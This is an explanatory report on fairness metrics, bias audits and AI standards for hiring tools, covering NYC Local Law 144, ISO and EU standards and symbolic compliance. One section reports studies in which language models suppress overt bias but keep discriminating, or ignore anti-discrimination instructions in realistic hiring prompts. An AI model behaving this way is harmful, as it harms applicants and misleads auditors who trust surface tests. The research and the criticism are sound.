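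The size of the sample matters too. If an employer picks 5 of 10 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.60, but picking one more person from the second group would raise it to 0.80. If the employer picks 5,200 of 10,000 and 4,300 of 10,000, the ratio is 0.83 and passes, although a gap that large between groups of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The rule is still useful as a warning of possible bias, because an official can apply it with only a count of applicants and selections by group, and does not have to accept the employer's view of who deserved the job. New York City later required bias auditors to calculate the same kind of ratio for hiring software.

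### A hiring tool that fails the rule and then passes

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 60 of the applicants from A and 30 of those from B are qualified. A screening tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group. It therefore selects 52 people from A (48 qualified and 4 unqualified) and 31 from B (24 qualified and 7 unqualified).

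The ratio of the selection rates is 31/52, or 0.60, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. Yet group membership doesn't change a qualified applicant's chance of being selected, or an unqualified applicant's. The tool's selections are less reliable for B, though, since about 92% of the people it selects from A are qualified, compared with 77% of those it selects from B.

Now suppose the employer only wants to pass. Four-fifths of 52 is 41.6, so the employer needs 42 people from B. It draws the 11 more it needs at random from the 69 whom the tool rejected. Only 6 of those 69 are qualified, so the draw will add about one qualified person and ten unqualified ones. The ratio rises to 0.81 and the tool passes. The table gives the results, using the metrics' usual names.

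| Metric | What should be equal | Original tool (A / B) | After the random draw (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants selected | 52% / 31% | 52% / 42% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% / 80% | 80% / 83% |
| Predictive equality | Share of unqualified applicants selected | 10% / 10% | 10% / 24% |
| Predictive parity | Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 92% / 77% | 92% / 60% |

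A fifth metric, equalised odds, combines equal opportunity and predictive equality. The original tool satisfied it exactly, but the altered one does not. The draw also violates what Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues call individual fairness, the idea that similar people should be treated similarly, because the employer picks some rejected applicants from B over others who are just as good. The draw leaves out five of the six qualified people in B whom the tool had missed. If the groups differed by race or sex, it would probably be illegal in the United States, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from altering employment test results on those grounds.

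An even worse option is for the employer to turn away 14 of the 52 people selected from A, which would make the ratio 31/38, or 0.82. About 13 of the 14 would be qualified, and nobody in B would benefit.

A better tool would not solve the problem. A tool that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would pick 60 people from A and 30 from B, for a ratio of 0.50, which is lower than the flawed tool's.

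The original tool may still have been unfair. The employer may have defined "qualified" by resemblance to past employees, most of whom came from group A. In that case, some of the 70 people in B labeled unqualified might be able to do the job, and the tool's error rates would be equal only under the employer's flawed definition. This is a problem of construct validity, and it affects any metric that relies on the label. Alternatively, the label may be sound, and B may have fewer qualified applicants because its members had worse schools. People disagree about how far an employer should make up for that. The four-fifths rule can't distinguish between these situations, but a low ratio is a reason to investigate.

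### Why the metrics conflict

The conflict in the example comes from arithmetic, and more careful programming cannot remove it. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, set out an identity that holds for any group and any tool that gives yes-or-no answers:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

In the hiring example, p is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected applicants who are qualified.

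The identity comes from writing the ratio of unqualified to qualified people selected in two ways. In a group of N applicants, the tool selects N × p × TPR qualified people and N × (1 − p) × FPR unqualified ones, so the ratio is the second number divided by the first. By the definition of PPV, the ratio is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for FPR gives the formula. The result is 1.5 × (4/48) × 0.8 = 0.10 for group A and (30/70) × (7/24) × 0.8 = 0.10 for group B.

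Suppose the employer requires selections to be equally reliable in both groups, with a PPV of 92% in each, and the tool still finds 80% of the qualified applicants. Only p then differs between the groups on the right-hand side of the equation, so the false positive rates must differ too. B's rate falls to about 2.9%, or 2 of the 70 unqualified applicants. An unqualified applicant from A is then 3.5 times as likely to be selected as one from B. The tool makes fewer mistakes than before, but it selects only 26 people from B, so the four-fifths ratio drops from 0.60 to 0.50.

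*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for tools that give each person a probability. It considers three conditions: a given score means the same thing in every group, the average score of people who turn out positive is the same in every group, and the average score of people who turn out negative is also the same in every group. All three can hold only if the groups have the same share of positives or the tool predicts perfectly.

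These results explain much of the dispute over COMPAS. Journalists reported that it had a higher rate of false alarms for Black defendants than for white defendants. Its makers replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups. Mulligan and colleagues say the dispute was bitter partly because it was unclear how each side was assessing fairness.

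The mathematics rules out only exact equality, and a standard may allow some tolerance. Suppose 50% of applicants are qualified in one group and 45% in another, and a tool has a TPR of 80% and a PPV of 90% in both. The false positive rates are then about 8.9% and 7.3%, and the four-fifths ratio is 0.90. A standard that tolerated gaps of five percentage points would accept this tool on every metric in the table. The choice of metric matters most when groups differ widely, and people often suspect past discrimination in those cases.

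### How ISO, the ITU and India handle the choice

The international documents mostly describe the options and leave the choice to the user. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 report, defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of objects, people or groups. This definition has to be neutral, because a tool that sorts loan applications must treat some of them differently. Under the report's definition of fairness, the way a system treats people and the results it produces must fit "established facts, beliefs and norms", and neither favouritism nor unjust discrimination may decide them. But established norms may be unfair, and the definition does not identify which discrimination is unjust.

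The report covers demographic parity, equality of opportunity, equalised odds and predictive equality, and it advises users to analyse trade-offs between criteria. One of its positive examples is a hiring system whose developers favour one sex to make up for past underrepresentation. An auditor who preferred equal error rates might mark the same system down.

ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (TS 12791, 2024) builds on that report and moves from measuring bias to treating it. It calls for developers to choose acceptance criteria at the start of a project and to consider overlaps between groups, which could reveal that a tool fails Black women in particular. It describes its techniques as "agnostic of context", which makes them usable in many industries, but developers cannot use them to decide whether a gap between groups should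 be closed.

The European bodies approved TS 12791 in October 2024 as a technical specification for provisional application, initially for three years (CEN-CENELEC, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks*, 2024). A provider who follows it gains no presumption of conformity. Davis and Schmidt argue in *Standardised bias?* (2025) that the available documents avoid the contested questions of what bias is and how to mitigate it properly. They think agreement is politically difficult for a worldwide body such as ISO. Danish Standards, the Danish national body, acknowledges the same limit in its own specification, which offers no guidance on determining what is fair and leaves readers to decide which biases they want.

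India has gone further towards a single number. In 2023 its Telecommunication Engineering Centre published a standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes the standard's three steps: assessing the risk of bias with a questionnaire, setting thresholds, and testing. Its Fairness Score combines several metrics into one figure for the whole system. The standard covers only data in tables and models trained on labelled examples, although work to extend it is under way. An ITU study group has listed the Fairness Score and a related Bias Index in a draft on evaluating conversational AI. Agarwal, who works for India's telecommunications department and helped to devise the score, presents such figures as a way to make assessments comparable.

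A combined score has some merit, because an employer who games one metric may do worse on another. In the hiring table, the simple average of the four gaps between A and B rises from 9 percentage points with the original tool to 15 after the random draw, which makes the manipulation visible. But if the score includes only demographic parity and equal opportunity, the average gap falls from 10.5 points to about 7, and the random draw looks like an improvement. Whoever picks the metrics and their weights therefore makes the ethical choice, and the final score hides that choice, as an F1 score does.

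The European Commission avoids this kind of total in a method for assessing how EU-funded AI research affects fundamental rights. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that researchers grade likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores and without averaging across rights. Good results on privacy therefore can't offset a serious threat to equality. The grades still depend on judgement, so two assessors may disagree.

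### The European draft on bias

The AI Act's rules on data require providers of high-risk systems to look for possible biases and take steps against them. CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18283 to explain how. A working draft circulated in March 2026, and the European Trade Union Confederation used a five-week consultation to propose more guidance on reducing bias, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The public draft opened for comment in October.

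The draft, as Napolitano describes it, openly acknowledges that a system cannot optimise every bias metric at once. It sets no universal pass mark and instead prescribes how a provider must reach and record a decision:

1. The provider identifies the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.
2. For each risk, it chooses a metric and justifies the choice.
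3. It fixes the tolerated error before it runs any tests.
4. It records all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

This corrects several faults in the older documents. The Charter's list includes sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, so a provider can't test only the one group on which its tool does well. Because the provider must give reasons, an inspector can see the ethical choice it made. A fixed tolerance prevents a provider from finding a gap of 14 points and then declaring that 15 is acceptable.

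The draft also requires the provider to show that the system is acceptable, which matters when data are scarce. Suppose a tool finds 80 of 100 qualified applicants in one group and 8 of 10 in another. A conventional test would find no difference, but ten cases are too few to show that the tool is fair, as in the melanoma example. A careless provider might still report that it is. Under the draft's approach, too little evidence should count against the tool.

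### What the draft leaves to providers

The provider still picks the metric and the tolerance. One company could choose equal opportunity and sell the original hiring tool, with its ratio of 0.60. Another could choose demographic parity, tolerate a ratio of 0.80 and add people at random. Each would need a justification, and both could be sincere and well written. The draft is clearer about requiring providers to document their choice than about which choices are unacceptable.

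The official scope also refers to what the companies want. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for the draft, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". It adds "in the context of the AI Act", so a company probably could not ignore racial bias by declaring it wanted. But a rejected applicant may object to a gap that both the seller and the employer regard as a normal result of efficient hiring, as Meta regarded the gap in its advertisements.

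A harder practical problem is finding out who belongs to which group. Employers often know an applicant's sex and age but seldom know their religion or sexual orientation. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the Act allowed providers to process such sensitive data to correct bias, but only under strict conditions. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, who convenes the working group responsible for the draft, explained why it did not standardise that provision. The provision permits this processing but does not require it, and the committee lacked earlier work and specific expertise. Davenport also asked how anyone would standardise a phrase such as "strictly necessary". A provider may therefore name a group in its bias profile without having the data to test how the tool treats it.

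The draft requires testing of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. Output and outcomes can differ. Recruiters who learn that 92% of the tool's selections from A are qualified, against 77% from B, may start to interview people from A first. The tool's error rates would still be equal, but fewer qualified people from B would get jobs. An employer could discover this only by following applicants past screening. The provider does not run the interviews, so it may need the employer's records to do the same.

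Napolitano adds that the people affected will not see the bias profile, because only providers and authorities share it. Rejected applicants have some rights to an explanation, but no right to know in advance which fairness goal a provider chose or how much error it tolerates. Outside auditors usually won't examine that choice before a sale either, since the developers of most systems for employment, credit, education and welfare assess their own products. The Facebook case became public because a campaign group investigated, which doesn't happen with most CV-sorting software.

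More detailed rules could reduce this discretion. Adrian Byrne, who contributed to the standard under a research fellowship, set out to add missing detail on detecting and mitigating bias, using a worked example. But Davis and Schmidt see a risk that a vague standard will give providers little help and that a prescriptive one will not fit the variety of AI systems and social values. A compulsory four-fifths ratio would be precise, but the perfect hiring tool would fail it and the random draw would pass.

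The committee can ask for more evidence without imposing one metric on every use. It could require providers to report all four rates in the hiring table for each group, whichever rate they target. An inspector would then see that the random draw had narrowed one gap and widened the other three. If providers also had to publish those rates, applicants and campaign groups could see this too.

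## What happened when New York City required bias audits of hiring tools?

New York City's Local Law 144 makes some employers publish how often their hiring software selects people from each group. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Researchers and state auditors have examined it closely, so it is the best-documented test of a numerical fairness rule in force.

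### What the law requires

An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" for a job in the city only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Violations carry penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, specifies how auditors must calculate bias in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

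For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups, as in the four-fifths rule. If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and uses the share of each group that scored above it in place of the selection rate. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

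New York set no pass mark for these ratios. The Department's own worked example is an employer that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". These are four of its groups:

| Group | Applicants | Share above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 12 | 50% | 0.67 |
| White men | 20 | 35% | 0.47 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish these figures and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could still sue under other discrimination laws. The groups are so small that three more high scores among the Asian women would have doubled their ratio.

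### What the ratios leave out

New York City's law does not require auditors to test for bias by age or disability. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) mentions the first case of algorithmic hiring bias that the federal employment regulator settled, in 2023. The software in that case automatically rejected older applicants, and a New York auditor might have found nothing wrong with it.

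The ratios also don't show whether a tool can identify people who would do the job well. For example, software that picked applicants by lottery would get ratios close to 1 for any large group.

Employers that use scoring tools often set their cut-off far from the median score. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00. The employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 16 are men and 4 are women. The published ratio is still 1.00, although a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's.

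Missing data can matter even more. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and the race of another x applicants is unknown. If any number of those x people could belong to the group, its true selection rate lies between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

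In the Department's example, a CV-screening tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, but the audit left out 250 applicants of unknown race or sex. Depending on who they were, the true ratio could be from 0.51 to 1.27. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated the same kind of range for the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

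Some audits used no data from real applicants. Employers without enough records are allowed to use test data, and 16% of the audit reports did so. In some cases the auditor generated the scores with a random number function, so the results didn't measure the tool's bias. Employers are also allowed to share an audit that pools records from several companies. Readers often can't tell how much of the data came from a particular employer, whose cut-off may be much higher than the others'.

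### How the definition narrowed

These faults affect only audited tools, and most employers have published no audit. One reason is how the law defines a covered tool. According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, the law covers software whose output employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". That could include much recruitment software, depending on what "substantially" means.

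The Department settled the meaning in three rounds of rulemaking. Its first draft, as Ray and Paretti (2022), in *New York City Proposes Rules on Automated Employment Decision Tools*, observed, set out to "define and limit" the phrase. A second draft in December 2022 changed the definition again, in the Department's words "to ensure greater focus". Under the final rule of April 2023, a tool counts only if the employer does one of three things:

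- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's

The final rule widened another part of the definition by dropping a condition about how developers had refined the software, according to Mondaq's *NYC issues final regulations on automated employment decision tools law*. But the rule kept the limits on "substantially assist".

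Suppose an employer gives equal weight to the software's score and a recruiter's rating. Because the score doesn't outweigh the rating, the employer needs no audit unless it uses the score to overrule the recruiter. A competitor that gives the same software's score 60% of the weight does need an audit, so only the competitor's applicants get the law's protection.

*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) analysed the 46 public comments from the last round of rulemaking. Civil society groups often asked the Department to remove the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the Department did. Any definition has to exclude some uses, since a recruiter may glance at a score and ignore it, but this test depends on how much weight an employer gives the score, which outsiders cannot see. Employers do not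 have to register their decision that a tool is exempt, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge it.

### The search for audits at 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for bias audits as if they were applying for jobs. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students searched each employer's website and its pages on two job sites for up to 30 minutes. The researchers then checked what the students had found and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

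| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The students found no audit for 95% of these employers, but that does not show that all of them broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may still be looking for an auditor, may have commissioned an audit and withheld the result, or may have posted the audit where the students could not find it. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Outsiders can count the employers that visibly complied but cannot tell how many of the others were required to, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

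Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law changed that company's behaviour without leading it to publish a ratio, so a count of audits leaves out some of the law's effects.

In the audits that the students found, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate that rule, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial motive to withhold a bad audit, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case that relies on a published ratio could cost much more. The evidence is consistent with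 employers hiding bad results, though Wright and colleagues stress that it can't prove this.

The larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled looks less favourable, because 53% of its audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the finding of Wright and colleagues, who counted low ratios rather than audits containing them. They had 13 distinct reports with about 30 ratios each, so their nine low ratios could have come from as many as nine reports. An audit with many small groups is also likely to contain a low ratio by chance, so the 53% is not the share of tools that discriminate.

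### Auditors who depend on their clients

The law places its duties on employers, but software vendors often hold the data. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023 and heard that vendors were reluctant to share data, sometimes because of confidentiality agreements. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

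This makes it easy for a dishonest auditor to skew the results. One interviewee said that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", and added that the firm would never do so. Another described a client that had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. Some auditors guessed race and sex from names, although the rules forbid it.

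To keep auditors independent, the final rule excludes anyone who helped develop or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a direct financial interest in either. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and many auditing firms also sell advice on AI. Since 2002, American law has barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Two interviewees worried that their fees might compromise their independence, while others thought that working closely with clients led to better data and better audits. Some employers had another department do the audit and called it independent, which the final rule appears to forbid.

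Sixteen interviews can't establish how common these practices are. The interviewees also reported some benefits. One said the audits had led clients to document their AI systems and start staff discussions about responsible use.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the Department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the Department's procedures, made test calls to the city's complaints line and repeated the Department's review of 32 companies. They found at least 17 potential violations in that group, where the Department had found one problem.

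Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these 17 concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. They explain that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. Neither count therefore covers employers that had posted nothing, which may have committed the worst breaches.

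The Department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, but received very few. A technology vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two in two years. The complaints line misrouted 75% of the test calls, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even a working line would have limited value, because applicants who receive no notice seldom know that software has scored them.

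The Department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this claim is weak because it had hardly looked beyond the employers that had published audits. It said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, monitor the yearly audits and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without them, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

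Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the Department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that it does. The Department cited limited resources, which suggests that it did not consider such investigations illegal.

Those resources have since grown, which gives the Department less reason to wait for complaints. The law was still in effect in August 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) described a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division at the Department. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority.

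### Was publication ever meant to certify fairness?

A defender of the law can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that the city wanted to inform applicants and did not promise that audited tools were fair. Under the plan described in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a job seeker reads the audit, judges whether the software is likely to be biased against her and decides whether to apply. Employers then adopt less biased tools to attract applicants. On this view, a published ratio of 0.33 is a success, because it gives applicants, journalists and lawyers something to act on. The law did bring unfavourable figures into the open, since 53% of the audits reported a low ratio. One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared the law to a first pancake, which is always bad but has to come before the better ones.

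The defence explains why there is no pass mark, but the information has to reach applicants and be useful to them. The students often failed to find audits within half an hour, and none of the reports they found contained enough information to help someone decide whether to apply. DLA Piper describes a right to "opt out" of the software, but the final rule does not require employers to offer any alternative. Applicants also have no figures on human recruiters' bias to compare with the software's. Some companies present the audits as certificates. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that said its audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases".

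Few audits were published because of the law's definition and weak enforcement, so their small number is little evidence of whether impact ratios are a good measure. The evidence against the measure comes from the published audits, which omitted some applicants and used unrealistic cut-offs. Strict enforcement could produce more audits, but it would not help the Asian women in the "culture fit" example, since an employer can lawfully publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool. A required minimum ratio might help them, but it would also give employers another reason to declare their tools exempt.

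Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. Applicants could then find them easily. Employers that consider their tools exempt would still be missing from the register, unless they also had to record the exemption and their reasons for it.

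## Do standards for management and human oversight protect people or produce paperwork?

New York's law at least requires employers to publish a number. Most AI standards instead require activities, such as keeping a risk register, training staff or appointing someone to review the system's decisions. Standards committees have practical reasons to prefer procedures. An auditor can check that a company has a testing plan before its product goes on sale, while wrongful rejections are discovered months later, and only if someone looks for them. The same procedure can also apply to both exam scoring and surgical robots, even though they have no common error rate. And committee members who disagree about how much risk job applicants should bear can still agree that every company should assess that risk and record the result.

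A procedure protects people only if the staff who carry it out find problems and fix them. A company can complete every step and change nothing, and its files may look much like those of a careful competitor.

### How symbolic compliance develops

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman described how this happened with the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible forms that a rule asks for without the effect that lawmakers wanted. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, call the wider process "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that a law regulates come to shape what the law means. It has four steps:

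1. Legislators pass a vague law. The civil rights statutes prohibited discrimination but did not explain what an employer had to do to comply.
2. Employers create visible structures, such as anti-discrimination policies, complaints procedures and equal opportunity offices. Some give those offices no real authority.
3. The structures spread until they look like normal good practice, and lawyers assure employers that having them is a protection against lawsuits.
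4. Judges treat the existence of a structure as evidence that the employer did not discriminate, without asking whether it works.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, tested the last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded whether the judge had examined each structure or simply relied on it. Judges simply relied on about as many structures as they examined. By 1999, this unexamined reliance appeared in more than 35% of district court opinions, up from 20–30% in the 1970s and 1980s.

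In an extreme case from 2000, an employee of the glassmaker Baccarat said that her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, in her case the man she accused, and did not protect them from retaliation. The judge acknowledged this reporting rule but dismissed her testimony about fear of retaliation as unsupported and ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

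Employees in the sample won at least a partial victory 43% of the time. In Krieger and colleagues' statistical model, each structure that a judge accepted without examination cut the odds of such a victory by about two-thirds. One unexamined policy would lower an employee's chance from 43% to about 20%. A policy that the judge had examined and found adequate would lower it to about 19%, so an unexamined policy helped the employer almost as much.

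Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the policy swayed judges or whether judges decided for the employer on other grounds and cited the policy afterwards. They doubt that the second explanation accounts for everything, because the effect was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees. Their evidence comes from one country and ends in 1999. Either explanation gives employers a reason to keep a policy that doesn't work.

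Judges gradually came to rely on these structures, although none of the American statutes required them. The AI Act writes a similar reliance into law. It uses vague terms such as "acceptable" risk, providers respond with documented systems, and the presumption of conformity replaces the judges' inference. The EU has a safeguard that the American courts lacked, because the Commission assesses each standard before citing it. However, the Commission assesses only the text, and providers can still apply a good standard badly.

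### Fairness on the surface

The same pattern can appear in a model's output even if nobody intends it. In *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, Botelho and Wang (2026) asked GPT, OpenAI's language model, to evaluate identical start-up pitches, changing only the founder's name to suggest a different sex or race. Across 26,000 evaluations, the model did not systematically score founders from underrepresented minorities lower. It tended to avoid ranking them last but was no more likely to pick them as the winner, so an investor who funds only the winner would give them no more money.

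That result alone does not show unfairness, because identical pitches should have an equal chance of winning. A second set of experiments gives better evidence. The model saw each pitch together with an opinion that imitated a biased human judge. It only partly corrected opinions that were openly biased about identity, and it corrected opinions less when they presented the bias as neutral business criticism. Botelho and Wang call this symbolic compliance, because the model suppresses overt discrimination without changing how it evaluates people. The comparison with employers is loose, since a model has no lawsuits to avoid. But a company that tested only for openly biased language could find no problem and miss the bias that recruiters are most likely to put in writing.

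A test can also be too simple to reveal a problem. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructing leading models of that year not to discriminate failed to remove bias once the prompt included realistic details about the job. Earlier studies had suggested that such instructions could work. In the realistic setting, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. Altering the model's internal representations of race and sex reduced the bias much more reliably. A company that relied on the instruction could still have shown an auditor a written policy, a safeguard and a successful test.

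### Two meanings of "risk"

A risk register is a list of what could go wrong, how likely and serious each problem is, and what the company will do about it. Its contents depend on how "risk" is defined. ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) contrasts the two definitions and notes that the Act's matches the one in other EU product safety laws.

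The difference matters for a hiring tool. Fortune (2026) describes Pymetrics, which scores applicants on games they play and reuses the scores for up to 330 days. Someone who applies to two companies that use the tool is evaluated only once, so one low score can shut them out of both. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, who studied the tool, warn that AI screening software is widespread, highly consequential and opaque to the public.

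Suppose a company sells a tool that works this way. The table compares two registers for it, one based on the seller's objectives and one on harm to people.

| Event | Register based on the seller's objectives | Register based on harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| The tool rejects qualified people from one group more often | Possible lawsuit and loss of customers | Discrimination and lost jobs |
| Several employers reuse the same low score | Lower costs, so a benefit | One error excludes a person from many jobs |
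| Recruiters accept scores without checking them | Faster hiring, which customers like | Nobody corrects wrong rejections |
| A newspaper reports that the tool is biased | Serious damage to reputation | No new harm, and perhaps some protection |

The registers can also lead to opposite decisions about the same fault. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 300 qualified people a year because of an error that would cost €50,000 to repair. The seller estimates a 1% chance each year that somebody will discover the error and win €500,000 in court. Its expected loss is €5,000 a year, so on financial grounds it could reasonably leave the error alone for years, even though the harm to applicants is already certain.

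Under the ISO definition, a company can make the fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to assess a system's consequences for individuals and society. A conscientious company might therefore fill in both columns of the table. But the definition also lets the company decide how much the applicants' interests count among its objectives, and offset a loss in one place with a gain in another. Under the Act, the company must list risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever it wants.

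### From ISO/IEC 42001 to the European standards

In May 2024, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, presented several mismatches between the Act and two standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk guidance in ISO/IEC 23894. The standards define risk differently from the Act, focus on the organisation more than the product, offer guidance more than firm requirements, and leave gaps in the technical subjects the Act covers. The point about guidance applies mainly to ISO/IEC 23894, since auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001.

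The focus on the organisation is probably the most serious mismatch for the people affected. Suppose a company sells three hiring tools and has good policies, trained staff and regular management reviews. It could earn a certificate for its management system even if one of the tools had never been tested on applicants over 60, and the certificate would not give those applicants the evidence they need about that tool.

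*Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, an earlier study for the Joint Research Centre by Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023), noted that the European bodies already planned to fill many of the gaps. According to the trade union confederation ETUC (2024), JTC 21 later declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, citing the specific European context, and started its own standard on quality management. The drawback was that writing a standard from the ground up can take a long time, as the Joint Research Centre observed in October 2024, and late standards were one reason legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

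The labels on standards can confuse buyers. ISO/IEC 23894 is also a European standard, which ETUC (2025) lists as EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024. The letters "EN" mean only that the European standards bodies adopted it, not that the Commission has cited it.

EN 18286, which the Commission cited in October 2026, addresses the mismatch by tying quality management to the Act. Its working title was "Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes". In business, "quality" usually means that customers get what they ordered, and the customer for hiring software is the employer. EU product law uses the word for the level of safety and other public goals that the legislation aims for, so it also covers the interests of rejected applicants.

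The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires a provider to have written policies and procedures for the whole life of a system:

- **Before sale**, the provider needs a strategy for complying with the law and procedures for checking the design and for testing and validating the system.
- **After sale**, it has to monitor the system and report serious incidents.
- **Throughout**, it must manage data and risks, keep records, communicate with authorities and make clear who is accountable for what.

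The seller of three hiring tools would therefore need procedures for testing each high-risk tool and monitoring it after sale. But a quality management system can only ensure that somebody runs a test and acts on the result. The other standards, most of which are unfinished, cover how well the tool must perform. The presumption of conformity that comes with EN 18286 likewise covers only the quality system, not the accuracy or fairness of the product.

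The Commission's request binds the committee drafting prEN 18228, "AI Risk Management" (listed on the AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* page), to the Act's definition of risk and to Article 9. Under Article 9, a provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them, and repeat the evaluation when data from actual use come in. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

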